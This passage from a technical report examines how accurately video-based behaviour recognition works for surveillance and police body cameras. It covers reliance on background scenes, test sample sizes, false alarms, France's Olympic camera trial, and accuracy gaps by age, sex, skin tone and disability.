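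Camera position alone can be enough to make a model fail. Ali and colleagues tested models on clips of daily activities at home, without training them further. In the main test, X-CLIP recognised 54% of the clips of someone reading a book, and ViFi-CLIP recognised 47%. In a second test with different camera views, the two models recognised 0% and 4%. On drone footage with 155 actions, the best of five models reached 5.9%. An audit in Delft also found that accuracy changes with the background and the camera's distance.

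Country is harder to isolate because streets, clothes, rooms and cameras all vary with it. Kinetics heavily over-represents North America. *AViD Dataset* (2020) introduced a collection of openly licensed videos from many countries, intended to be more diverse. It includes the actions in Kinetics and hundreds more, with videos from sites such as Flickr and Instagram. With clips labelled by country, a developer can train on some countries and test on the rest.

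On the activity pictures, the fine-tuned network's kappa was 72% lower in relative terms for Sichuan than for Oxfordshire. LLaVA's was 52% lower, compared with about 10% for a person.

### Whether broad pretraining dilutes the problem

Foundation models learn from millions of sources, so quirks in how a single dataset was collected, such as a team filming all its fights in the same yard, should average out. More data can't remove patterns that the whole web shares, such as people skiing on snow and cooking in kitchens, because a larger sample of the web will contain them too.

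The evidence fits this distinction fairly well. Chung and colleagues compared networks with and without pretraining on IG65M, a huge collection of web videos. For one CSN network, pretraining raised the share of swapped clips in which it named the person's action from 19.5% to 25.3%, but it also raised the share in which it named the background's action from 30.8% to 32.1%. They suspect that pretraining makes networks better at recognising everything in the picture, both person and scene. The one TSN network they compared did slightly better on both measures after pretraining on web images.

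Model size has a similar effect. The large InternVL3 chose the person's action five points more often than the small one, but nearly all of that gain came from choosing the three unrelated answers less often, and the background misled it just as often. Both versions did better than SlowOnly, which is the best evidence here for broad pretraining. CLIP and SigLIP2, also trained on web data, chose the person's action less often than SlowOnly, though they were given only one frame.

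Fine-tuning can worsen this problem. Zhu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on detailed descriptions of actions wrote longer and more specific accounts, but included actions nobody in the video performed, such as opening a drawer and taking out a bowl. They think the models connect the words with the kitchen more easily than with the movement, because the kitchen is visible in every frame and the movement is brief. A developer who pays for more detailed labels may therefore get a model whose errors are more convincing.

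### Reducing the reliance on scenes

The most direct remedy is to choose training clips so that the location does not help identify the behaviour, as Li and colleagues did with diving. This is fairly easy for a fixed camera, because the developer can add hours of ordinary footage from the same square where actors staged the fights.

If the dataset already exists, developers can change the training. Choi and colleagues added a second network that tries to name the kind of place from the first network's features. The first network then minimises

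L = error on the action − λ × error on the place

with λ = 0.5, so it improves by making the place harder to identify. They also masked the people in some clips and trained the network to be unsure about those. The second network's accuracy in naming the place fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing gives 0.3%. After fine-tuning on new datasets, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101, from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB-51 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. These are modest gains, and the relative gain was largest on Diving48, where the scene helps least.

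Zhou and colleagues compared several changes to SlowOnly, using 50 Kinetics actions:

| Training clips | Accuracy on ordinary clips | Swapped clips: person's action | Swapped clips: background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| People only, no background | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Both, with a learned weighting | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| Original clips plus copies with random backgrounds | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% |

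Removing the background almost eliminates the error but halves accuracy on ordinary clips, because the scene helps to identify many actions. That loss may matter less for a street camera, where fights and hugs take place on the same pavement. Mannheim's stick figures remove objects as well as the background, so the software can't infer a fight from a bar setting, but it also can't detect a knife.

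Developers who can't retrain a large model can change the prompt. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person and ignore the background reduced its background answers by 4.75 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt 20 times, using the results of each attempt, and the best version reduced them by 9.85 points. This method needs no new labels, but developers need a set of swapped clips to measure progress.

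Zhu and colleagues trained a model that describes video by inserting each action clip at a random point among unrelated background clips and having the model describe only the action. In a second stage, they rewarded it for attending to the parts of the video that mattered most for the correct description. Human judges found that the rate of invented actions was 19.7%, compared with 28.8% after similar fine-tuning without these steps, and that the descriptions covered 75.6% of the real actions instead of 70.2%. However, the inserted clip keeps its own surroundings, so if every punch in the training data happens outside a bar, the model could still learn to associate punches with bars.

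## Testing accuracy on footage from the place of use

To find out how many fights a system will miss at a particular station, somebody has to run it on footage from that station's cameras and compare its output with correct labels. Swapping backgrounds and reversing frames can reveal that the system relies on the wrong cue, but not how many fights it will miss there.

### Why a test still needs labels

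A developer who uses a foundation model may not need labelled training footage, but still needs test footage labelled by hand. Calculating recall for fight detection, for example, requires a list of every fight in the test footage. If the model produced that list, its recall would always be 100%.

Scores on public datasets are a poor substitute for testing on local footage, because the cameras differ and the model's training data may have included the test videos. Developers who only write a prompt arguably need local test labels more than those who label thousands of training clips, because they may not have watched any of the footage and have no labelled clips to hold back for testing.

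### How many real fights a test needs

Suppose that a system's recall is near 90% and the developer wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points. With n real fights in the test and a recall of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

d = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, so the test needs about 139 real fights. If the system detects 125 of them, its true recall is probably between 85% and 95%.

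| Real fights in the test | Margin of error at 90% recall |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13 points |
| 50 | 8 points |
| 139 | 5 points |
| 385 | 3 points |
| 865 | 2 points |

The formula is only approximate for small tests and is useless for the five test fights in UCF-Crime. A system that misses 45% of all fights would still detect all five about one time in 20. The fights have to be separate incidents, since ten clips of one brawl are not ten independent tests. A sample of 139 fights is enough for only one overall figure. A developer who wants equally precise figures for day and night, or for different groups of people, needs about 139 fights for each.

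At the hypothetical rate of one fight every 500 camera-hours, recording 139 fights would take 69,500 camera-hours, which is nearly eight years for one camera or seven weeks for Mannheim's 59 cameras. Developers therefore have to rely on fights that somebody reported. If the unreported ones are mostly brief scuffles, which are probably harder to detect, the measured recall will be too high. Staff can act out extra examples, as they did at Willesden Green, but a good result on a staged fight mainly shows that the camera angle and lighting are adequate.

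The false alarm rate takes much less work to measure. Nearly every clip is harmless, so the developer can run the system, check only the alerts, and divide the number of false ones by the number of clips. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,400 ten-second clips, or 43 hours of footage. It makes sense to spread those hours over many cameras and kinds of weather, because one puddle can trigger the same false alert for hours.

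### How many alerts are real

Eighteen cameras that record all day produce 155,520 ten-second clips. Suppose that 2 of these clips contain a fight, and that the system has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On an average day it then produces

real alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

false alerts: 155,518 × 0.001 = 156

precision: 1.8 / (1.8 + 156) = 1.1%

The system correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless clips, yet about 99 in 100 alerts are false. Detecting every fight would raise precision to only 1.3%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about one clip in 86,000. The 75% precision that Marx understood Berlin to want would require a rate of about one in 259,000.

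Whether 156 false alerts a day are too many depends on how people respond to them. Sending a patrol to each one would be unreasonable. If a person can dismiss each one in 20 seconds, they take up 52 minutes a day, which may be acceptable if the system detects most fights.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic for a zero-shot system. The lowest rate Benschop and colleagues measured on fight videos without a privacy filter was 8.5%. At that rate, the 18 cameras would produce 13,200 false alerts a day.

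### Testing with the privacy filter on

An operator who blurs people before analysing the video has to test the system on blurred video. Benschop and colleagues compared three filters: blurring heads, replacing faces with computer-generated ones, and replacing whole bodies. Because accuracy in their study is the average of the results for fights and for ordinary scenes, one can work out the approximate recall as well:

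recall = 2 × accuracy − (100% − false alarm rate)

Each cell gives the recall, then the false alarm rate.

| Model | No filter | Heads blurred | Faces replaced | Bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 93%, 20.5% | 94%, 31.0% | 94%, 27.5% | 92%, 27.5% |
| NVILA, 8 billion | 79%, 14.0% | 77%, 16.0% | 80%, 19.0% | 64%, 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 89%, 24.5% | 88%, 33.5% | 89%, 26.5% | 87%, 35.5% |
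| VideoLLaMA-3, 7 billion | 75%, 8.5% | 72%, 10.5% | 61%, 3.0% | 51%, 2.0% |

Blurring heads hardly changed any model's recall, so most of the lost accuracy came from extra false alarms. Replacing bodies made VideoLLaMA-3 raise fewer false alarms but miss about half of the fights, which an operator could not have predicted from the results for Gemma. The team ran each test only once, and all four models are small and predate 2026, so the figures may not hold for newer models. The results are still a good reason to repeat the test whenever the filter or the model changes.

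### France's Olympic experiment

France has run the best-documented official trial at real places of use. A May 2023 law let public bodies analyse security camera footage in real time at large sports, leisure and cultural events. Four took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), covers eight kinds of event, which do not include fighting or theft.

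| Event | Committee's verdict | Correct alerts, of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory | RATP 1,222 of 1,546; SNCF 660 of 893 |
| Moving in a forbidden direction | Broadly satisfactory | Paris police 21 of 21 |
| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | RATP 305 of 346; Paris police 359 of 401 |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Paris police 2 of 2 |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | RATP 42 of 193; SNCF 206 of 629 |
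| Firearm | Uneven | Tested only in Cannes |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police 4 of 7 |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police dropped it before live use |

The RATP figures are from the Olympics, the police figures from the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures from 56 days at six events.

The software did best at locating people in a marked zone or following their direction, and did badly at tasks that required it to interpret what it detected. It could not distinguish people who had fallen from people who had lain down on purpose, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. It reported car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset as fires. During the Cannes film festival it identified outstretched arms, and even someone scratching their nose, as firearms, but missed some of the guns that police officers wore close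 to their bodies. Weapon detection improved later in the year, with lower cameras and better settings. At the Christmas market the software detected both soldiers' rifles and toy guns.

An alert can also be correct but useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were wrong, mostly because of station furniture, puddles and reflections. Another 81 were correct but showed cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. The software sometimes classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

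Many of the errors came from local conditions that pre-contract laboratory tests had not captured. Staff set up the cameras in good weather, but heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off. From certain angles, a passenger standing on a platform appeared to be on the tracks. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site outside Paris, moving branches and insects set off intrusion alerts.

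All the counts in the table measure precision, and recall remains largely unknown. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for checks on at least a sample of the footage, but only some operators made any, and only occasionally. SNCF searched its incident reports and found no event that the software should have detected. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering the zone, and the police confirmed at the evaluators' request that no other patrol had entered that day. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two events. The evaluators would also have liked staff to stage abandoned bags and intrusions.

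Without a measure of recall, a lack of alerts is hard to interpret. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. The crowds may have been calm, or the threshold may have been too high to be useful.

Few alerts led to action. RATP's staff referred 14 of their 1,569 correct alerts to the security control room. During the 13 days of the film festival, 17 cameras in Cannes produced 37,194 alarms, about two a minute for the one officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The Olympic sites were full of police who would have noticed most problems anyway, so the software had less chance to be useful there. The evaluators concluded that the software's operational value was limited but real, and greatest for detecting intrusions in places that staff could not cover.

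The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the scheme permanent or abandoning it. Parliament has since extended it twice. RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026) reports the final adoption of the second extension, part of a security law known as RIPOST, on 21 July 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by a group that campaigns against the technology, sets out the new rules:

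- The experiment, which an earlier law had extended to 2027, now runs until 2030.
- It is no longer limited to events, and also covers the surroundings of buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence.
- Each authorisation lasts up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

In September 2026 it was still unknown which buildings would be on the eligible list and whether the evaluation committee would continue. The law does not cover shops. According to La Quadrature du Net, France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority have declared software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets illegal, but many shops use it anyway.

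Longer authorisations could allow better tests. The evaluators found that a few days were too short to adjust the settings, and three months at one site would also give operators time to collect real incidents. The operators would still have to look for incidents that the software missed.

### Foundation models on police body-camera footage

Two collections published in 2026 test general-purpose models on real police video. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) labels public body-camera recordings second by second for actions that matter to research on police behaviour. The collection has 185 hours of footage from Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, DC, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students annotated clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed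 someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

The team tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, on classification and on multiple-choice questions. The best correctly identified what was happening in about 77% of the one-minute videos, and the worst in 11%. Results were weaker for high-risk actions such as "Weapon Out", which even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best video models in the test, struggled to predict. The 77% is an overall figure, so a police force looking for drawn guns cannot treat it as the recall for weapons.

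Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, blames training videos that are staged, well lit and clear, unlike body-camera footage, which is blurred and fast-moving. The named models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones. The team also did not test the specialised products that police departments already buy.

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested newer models on UKBWV-27, which contains 118 minutes of footage in 27 body-camera recordings from 16 British police forces. Each system had to find 16 types of event, such as handcuffing, Taser use and roadside searches, and transcribe speech. A detection counted if the event type was right and its time overlapped the reference by at least 0.3. The best system was the team's own hybrid, in which one model describes the pictures, another transcribes the sound and GPT-5 combines the results.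 GPT-5 also sorted the other systems' events into the 16 types.

| System | Event F1 | Events the recording does not support | Utterances with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with GPT-5 | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 63.1 would mean the hybrid missed 37% of the events. About one in seven events it reported had no support in the recording. The speaker errors, which include utterances a system left out, could do the most harm in a police record, because a system might attribute an officer's threat to the person under arrest.

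The hybrid's F1 varied widely between recordings, which the overall figure does not show. The hybrid scored 68.3 on the eight videos under two minutes, but only 53.0 on the seven longer than five minutes, which are probably closer to ordinary police recordings. On the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, it scored 49.7.

Mustafa and Husain say that the collection is a pilot and does not show how reliable the systems would be in use. News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so severe incidents are over-represented, and the recordings may still contain cuts from editing even though the team removed studio and CCTV footage. The recordings, or news reports about them, may also have been in the models' training data.

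The reference labels have weaknesses too. Two models proposed the events and two people corrected them, so an event that neither model proposed could easily be missing, and systems that also missed it would not be penalised. The team did not measure how well the two people agreed before they settled their differences. Another model judged which reported events had support. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 events and wrongly accepted one of the 25 unsupported ones, but with so few examples, its true error rate on unsupported events could be almost one in five. Since each system ran only once, the hybrid's lead of 2.5 points over Gemini may be due to chance.

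Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other general models in this test came out in 2026, so the test's results are more current than those of *EgoPolice* or Benschop and colleagues. But none of the three studies reports results for the strongest models on sale in December 2026. Those models may well do better, but a police force would have to test them on its own recordings to know.

### Using the model to search footage

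Jihoon Chung, one of the developers of *EgoPolice*, thinks even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for police use. That standard seems right for a system whose output goes straight into a record, but too strict for one that helps people decide what to watch. Police forces record far more than anyone can review. In a one-year London trial that Mustafa and Husain cite, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage. According to Princeton Engineering, most American departments delete footage after 90 days unless it is part of an investigation. A search that finds half of the serious incidents is much better than no review at all, and a wrong result takes a reviewer less than a minute to check.

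*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) tested this use with the police in Rochester, New York. The system runs Gemma 4 12B, an open model small enough for a single graphics card, so the recordings never leave the department. It divides each recording into 30-second windows, then describes each window, scores how unusual it is, and labels it "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". Two annotators independently judged 500 randomly chosen windows without seeing the system's output. Annotator A, the more inclusive of the two, gave 90 windows high priority.

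The next table follows from the precision that the team reports for the windows with the highest scores.

| Windows watched, of 500 | High-priority windows found, of 90 | Expected in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 24 | 9 |
| 100 | 43 | 18 |

A reviewer who watched only the top 25 windows would find more than three times as many important ones as by chance. But a reviewer who watched the top fifth would still miss more than half of the important windows. Russakovsky expects AI to cut review time a hundredfold or more. In this sample, that would mean watching at most five windows and missing at least 85 of the 90 important ones. A cut that large is realistic only for much rarer events.

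The categories worked less well than the scores. A reviewer who skipped everything labelled "Boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 windows that annotator A considered worth reviewing, including 42 of the 90 high-priority ones. Keita and colleagues therefore use the categories to decide what to review first, not to discard footage.

Annotator B considered only 59 windows worth reviewing, and the two annotators' kappa was 0.17. They seem to have had similar priorities but different thresholds, since A also chose 56 of B's 59 windows. The windows not marked "Boring" contain 47% of those worth reviewing by A's labels and about 57% by B's. A department therefore has to agree on which windows are worth reviewing before it can measure how much the system misses.

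Human review can remove false alerts, but it cannot recover an event that the system never showed anyone. It can also lose real ones:

share of events that lead to action = system's recall × share of real alerts that the reviewer accepts

If both are 90%, only 81% of the events lead to action. With 156 false alerts for every two real ones, a reviewer who has dismissed 80 in a row may well dismiss the next without looking properly.

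The opposite risk is that reviewers accept whatever the system reports. Mustafa and Husain want people to check every output against the footage before using it in a record. They warn that a wrong claim with a precise time can look as if someone has already checked it, although the times their systems attach to events also make checking quick. *OmniEye* may cite a window of footage only after running the model on it again, so it cannot cite footage that the model has not processed for that question. However, the model may repeat a mistake on the second run, such as taking a phone for a gun.

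French operators disagreed about how much help the software should give reviewers. It named the type of event but did not mark it on the image. RATP would have liked it marked, whereas SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without being influenced by the software. The evaluation did not compare the two approaches, and neither *OmniEye* nor UKBWV-27 measured how often reviewers notice errors.

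A department could measure this before relying on the system. It could give reviewers recordings with known events, show the model's output to only half of the reviewers, and make some of that output deliberately wrong. In daily use, reviewers could also watch a random sample of the footage that the system ranks lowest. Fifty "Boring" windows from Rochester would take 25 minutes to watch, and by annotator A's standard about 22 of them would be worth reviewing.

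## Measuring accuracy across skin tone, sex, age and disability

A system that detects nine in ten falls at a station may still miss most of the falls by wheelchair users. The overall figure hides this because it depends mainly on the largest group, as these invented numbers show:

| People who fell | Falls in the test | Falls detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no wheelchair | 900 | 828 | 92% |
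| 65 or over, no wheelchair | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Wheelchair users of any age | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 896 | 89.6% |

If the system had missed all 20 falls by wheelchair users, overall recall would still have been 88.8%.

The false alarm rate needs the same breakdown, because a mistaken alert can lead to a police check. At Willesden Green, for example, the fare evasion trigger flagged parents with children.

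### Why a system does worse for some people

Datasets often contain too few clips of a group to measure accuracy for it. Kinetics-600 shows mostly adults, and public datasets of children are scarce. *2D Pose Estimation based Child Action Recognition* (2022) therefore built one by picking out the children in eight Kinetics-600 categories.

A group can also appear in plenty of clips but mostly in certain behaviours. If young men play nearly all the thieves in a dataset and older women only shop, a network can learn to use age and sex as clues to theft. It may then flag a young man who reaches for his wallet and miss an older woman who steals. More clips from the same recordings would repeat the pattern.

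Image quality may differ between groups even when the training data is balanced. In a dim underpass, a camera may record less detail of a dark-skinned face or arm. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and a shop counter can hide most of a wheelchair user's body. In these cases, better lighting or another camera might help more than new training clips.

Developers can test for each of these causes. They can add training clips of the group and check whether the system becomes more accurate for it, compare groups within a single behaviour, and compare clips in which people appear equally bright and equally large.

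Comparing groups within each behaviour also avoids gaps that arise only because the groups' test clips contain different mixes of behaviours. Suppose a system is right on 95% of walking clips and 60% of falling clips, for younger and older people alike. If falls make up 5% of the younger people's clips and 30% of the older people's, and the rest show walking, overall accuracy is 93.3% for the younger people and 84.5% for the older people, but a comparison on falls alone would show no gap.

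### Children, older people and wheelchair users

The largest measured gap here comes from *ChildBot* (2020), a Greek project on robots that play with children. Twenty-eight children and a group of adults mimed 12 activities, such as cleaning a window or digging a hole. In South Korea, *ETRI-Activity3D* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) recorded 50 people aged 64 to 88 and 50 people in their twenties doing 55 everyday actions in an apartment. Both teams trained models on one age group and tested them on the other.

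| Study | Training data | Accuracy on adults (in their twenties for Jang and colleagues) | Accuracy on children or older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChildBot* | Adults | 87.4% | 56.5% |
| *ChildBot* | Children | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| *ChildBot* | Both | 86.3% | 74.3% |
| Jang and colleagues | Young adults | 85.0% | 74.9% |
| Jang and colleagues | Older people | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| Jang and colleagues | Both | 82.1% | 84.8% |

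A system trained on adults was 31 points less accurate on children than on adults. Training on children instead recovered 18 of those points, so missing examples explain more than half of the gap. The rest probably reflects how children move. According to *ChildBot*, the children used a wider range of movements than the adults, whose miming was more stereotyped. The sample is small. The method is also old and relies on hand-designed motion measurements, so a modern network might well have a smaller gap.

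For older people, the problem seems to be almost entirely a mismatch between training and use. The network did 10 points worse on older people when trained on young adults, and 19 points worse on young adults when trained on older people. Clips of older people were 41% longer on average and showed less movement between frames.

Jang and colleagues gave the network only stick figures, so their result bears directly on Müller's argument that a stick figure has no skin colour, sex or origin. A stick figure evidently still reveals age, or at least a way of moving that differs with age, and that was enough to lower accuracy for older people by 10 points.

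Research on smartwatches suggests that better networks won't close such gaps by themselves. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (2026) found that improvements on the usual tests with younger adults did not bring proportional improvements for older adults, and sometimes widened the gap. Pretraining on people of varied ages narrowed one measure of the gap from 41.4% to 12.1%, but lowered performance for younger adults by about 2%. The two age groups came mainly from different datasets, so some of the gap may be due to how the data was recorded.

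For wheelchair users, the evidence concerns an earlier step, finding the person in the picture. *WheelPose* (2024) tested a standard detector on 2,464 pictures of wheelchair users from YouTube. The detector's average precision for the box around the person was 35.2 out of 100. The score was 71.5 when a box had to overlap the correct one by only half, but 28.5 when it had to overlap by three quarters. The detector apparently found most people but often drew the box inaccurately. In a behaviour recognition system that cuts out each person before analysing them, such an error would affect every later step.

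This result doesn't measure a gap in recognising behaviour, and there is no comparable score for people without wheelchairs in similar pictures. Knopp said of the Hamburg trial that there was no information on the risk for people with disabilities, and the same seems true of much of the field.

### Men and women

Google checked its Kinetics dataset for gender imbalance when it released the dataset in 2017. According to *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, 340 of the 400 action categories either had no dominant gender or consisted mostly of clips in which gender could not be determined, for example because only hands were visible. Clips of shaving a beard and dunking a basketball showed mostly men, while clips of cheerleading and filling in eyebrows showed mostly women. The paper reports little evidence that this imbalance biased the classifiers, but calls the study preliminary. If the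 test clips had the same imbalance as the training clips, a classifier that used gender as a clue to cheerleading would have scored higher by doing so.

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) write in *Privacy Beyond Pixels* that researchers had already found bias by gender, skin colour and age in image recognition but have studied it much less in video. They created a gender skew in NTU RGB+D, in which the same people perform every action, by selecting clips so that one gender made up 95% of the examples of every action except hair brushing, where they reversed the ratio. They built a second version with the genders swapped, and also tested on Toyota Smarthome, which is already unbalanced.

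| Test | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU RGB+D, first skewed version | 46.8% | 56.2% | 9.4 points |
| NTU RGB+D, second skewed version | 55.2% | 50.2% | 5.0 points |
| Toyota Smarthome | 65.2% | 70.9% | 5.8 points |

The gap reversed when the skew did, which is good evidence that the skew caused it. The Smarthome gap is harder to interpret because the dataset includes only 18 people. One woman who sits with her back to the camera could account for much of it.

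### The Delft audit of skin tone

The effect of skin tone is hard to isolate in real videos because no two people perform an action identically. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, Delft University of Technology, 2026) uses computer-generated people instead. The software can replay exactly the same movement, in the same clothes and place, with a different skin texture.

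They generated

20 actions × 10 motions × 7 skin textures × 2 camera distances × 3 backgrounds = 8,400 clips

For actions with fewer than 10 motions in the software, the team repeated motions with different clothing. They then chose the camera distance and background that gave the best accuracy for each action, which left 1,400 of the clips for the skin tone test (200 motions in seven versions each).

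The team tried five networks trained on Kinetics-400. Two of them, X3D and Slow, did little better than guessing on the artificial clips, so the team dropped them and continued with MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP, which builds on CLIP. For every pair of skin textures s₁ and s₂, they calculated the divergence rate:

D(s₁, s₂) = number of motions whose predicted label differs between s₁ and s₂ / N

Here N is the number of motions. A network unaffected by skin tone would have a rate of zero. Some outputs of all three networks changed with skin tone. TC-CLIP was the most accurate of the three but had the highest divergence rate for every pair. In one example, a network classified a motion correctly as a cartwheel when the figure had light skin, but as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had dark skin.

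The team then tested whether some pairs of skin textures changed the answers more than others. Seven textures form 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, each network could be expected to produce about one significant result even if there were no real differences. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.24% here. After the correction, nearly all the significant differences disappeared, and Băltărețu and colleagues reported finding no significant bias between specific skin tones.

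The abstract refers to "evidence of systematic errors across groups", but the results support only the weaker claim that the networks' answers are not independent of skin tone. Even that claim needs a comparison the audit lacks, because any change to a picture will alter some answers, especially when a network was already unsure. The team could also have changed the colour of the shirt, by the same amount and over an area of the same size. If changing the shirt altered 10% of the answers and changing the skin altered 12%, only two percentage points would be specific to skin. TC-CLIP may be sensitive to skin tone in particular or to any change to the picture, and the two problems would need different remedies.

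The divergence rate also doesn't show for which skin tone the system is less accurate. Suppose that 24 of 200 answers change between a light and a dark texture, a rate of 12%. If nine of those motions were recognised only with light skin, three only with dark skin and 12 with neither, accuracy would be three percentage points lower for dark skin. If six were recognised only with light skin and six only with dark skin, the rate would still be 12%, but there would be no gap. A police force would therefore learn more from the accuracy for each texture than from the divergence rate.

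A non-significant result does not prove fairness either. The corrected test compares pairs with one another, so a network that changed a fifth of its answers for every pair would pass. All the clips had uniform lighting, so the audit could not test whether dark skin is harder to see at night. Each clip shows one person alone, so the audit covers no fights or arrests.

### Small gaps in newer models

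*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four general-purpose models that accept text, images, sound and video. The models classified whether volunteers in videos were rotating, standing, sitting, walking, lying down or waving. The videos came from Casual Conversations V2, a dataset with labels for age, gender and skin tone. The skin tone labels use the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale that runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

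| Model | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Women | Men | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 3n | 78.7% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni, 3 billion weights | 74.6% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 64.3% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 58.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Elobaid measures bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which was at most 2.3 points for these activities. With two groups, the standard deviation is only half the gap between them, so Phi-4's 2.3 corresponds to a difference of 4.5 points between women and men. The largest difference between any two groups was 5.2 points, for Gemini, between people in their forties and those aged 50 or over.

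The gaps are still modest, and no group did much worse with all four models. Gemini was more accurate for people with dark skin. These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the models work equally well for every group, because the models labelled 66% to 88% of the clips "standing". A model that gives this label regardless of the clip will be equally accurate for all groups that stand equally often. The age comparison is also limited because the oldest group starts at 50, when most people still move much as they did at 40.

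The study reports a sample of 20 videos per group. At 84% accuracy, 20 independent answers would give a margin of error of 16 percentage points, which could hide a serious gap between groups. The published percentages aren't all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 yes-or-no answers, so the scoring probably counted several moments in each video. Extra moments from the same video would narrow the margin only a little. All four models date from 2025, and the results don't show how their successors would perform.

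### How many occurrences a comparison needs

Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring either one, because both figures are uncertain. Suppose that recall is 90% for one group and 85% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs this many real occurrences from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

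With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683 occurrences per group.

| Recall in the two groups | Occurrences needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,834 |

A test with 59 falls per group can therefore detect a severe failure, such as the one in the invented table, but not a five-point gap. Comparing all 21 pairs of seven skin tones, with the Bonferroni correction, would raise the number of falls needed per group from 683 to about 1,300.

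Real footage is unlikely to provide enough examples of a small group. If wheelchair users are involved in 2% of fights, a developer would have to collect about 34,000 fights to get 683 that involve them. At a hypothetical rate of one fight per 500 camera-hours, Mannheim's 59 cameras would take 33 years to record that many.

Generated clips reduce the number of clips needed to detect a gap, because each motion appears with both light and dark skin, so differences in movement cancel out. If a system recognises 6% of motions only with light skin and 1% only with dark skin, about 220 motions are enough to detect the five-point gap. The Delft team's 200 motions could have revealed a gap of roughly that size in a single planned comparison, but probably not a smaller one.

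False alarm rates are easier to compare. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless clips per group, or 65 hours of footage at ten seconds per clip. An operator could collect that much footage of people with prams or walking sticks within months. The clips should show many different people, because one man with an unusual walk could trigger dozens of alerts and inflate his group's rate. There is little excuse for omitting this test, which addresses the complaint that some people are stopped more often without cause.

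### Which remedies work

The most obvious remedy is to collect more balanced footage, and it also has the best evidence.

| Remedy | Score for the disadvantaged group | Score for the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Older people in the training data, Jang and colleagues | 74.9% → 84.8% | Young adults: 85.0% → 82.1% |
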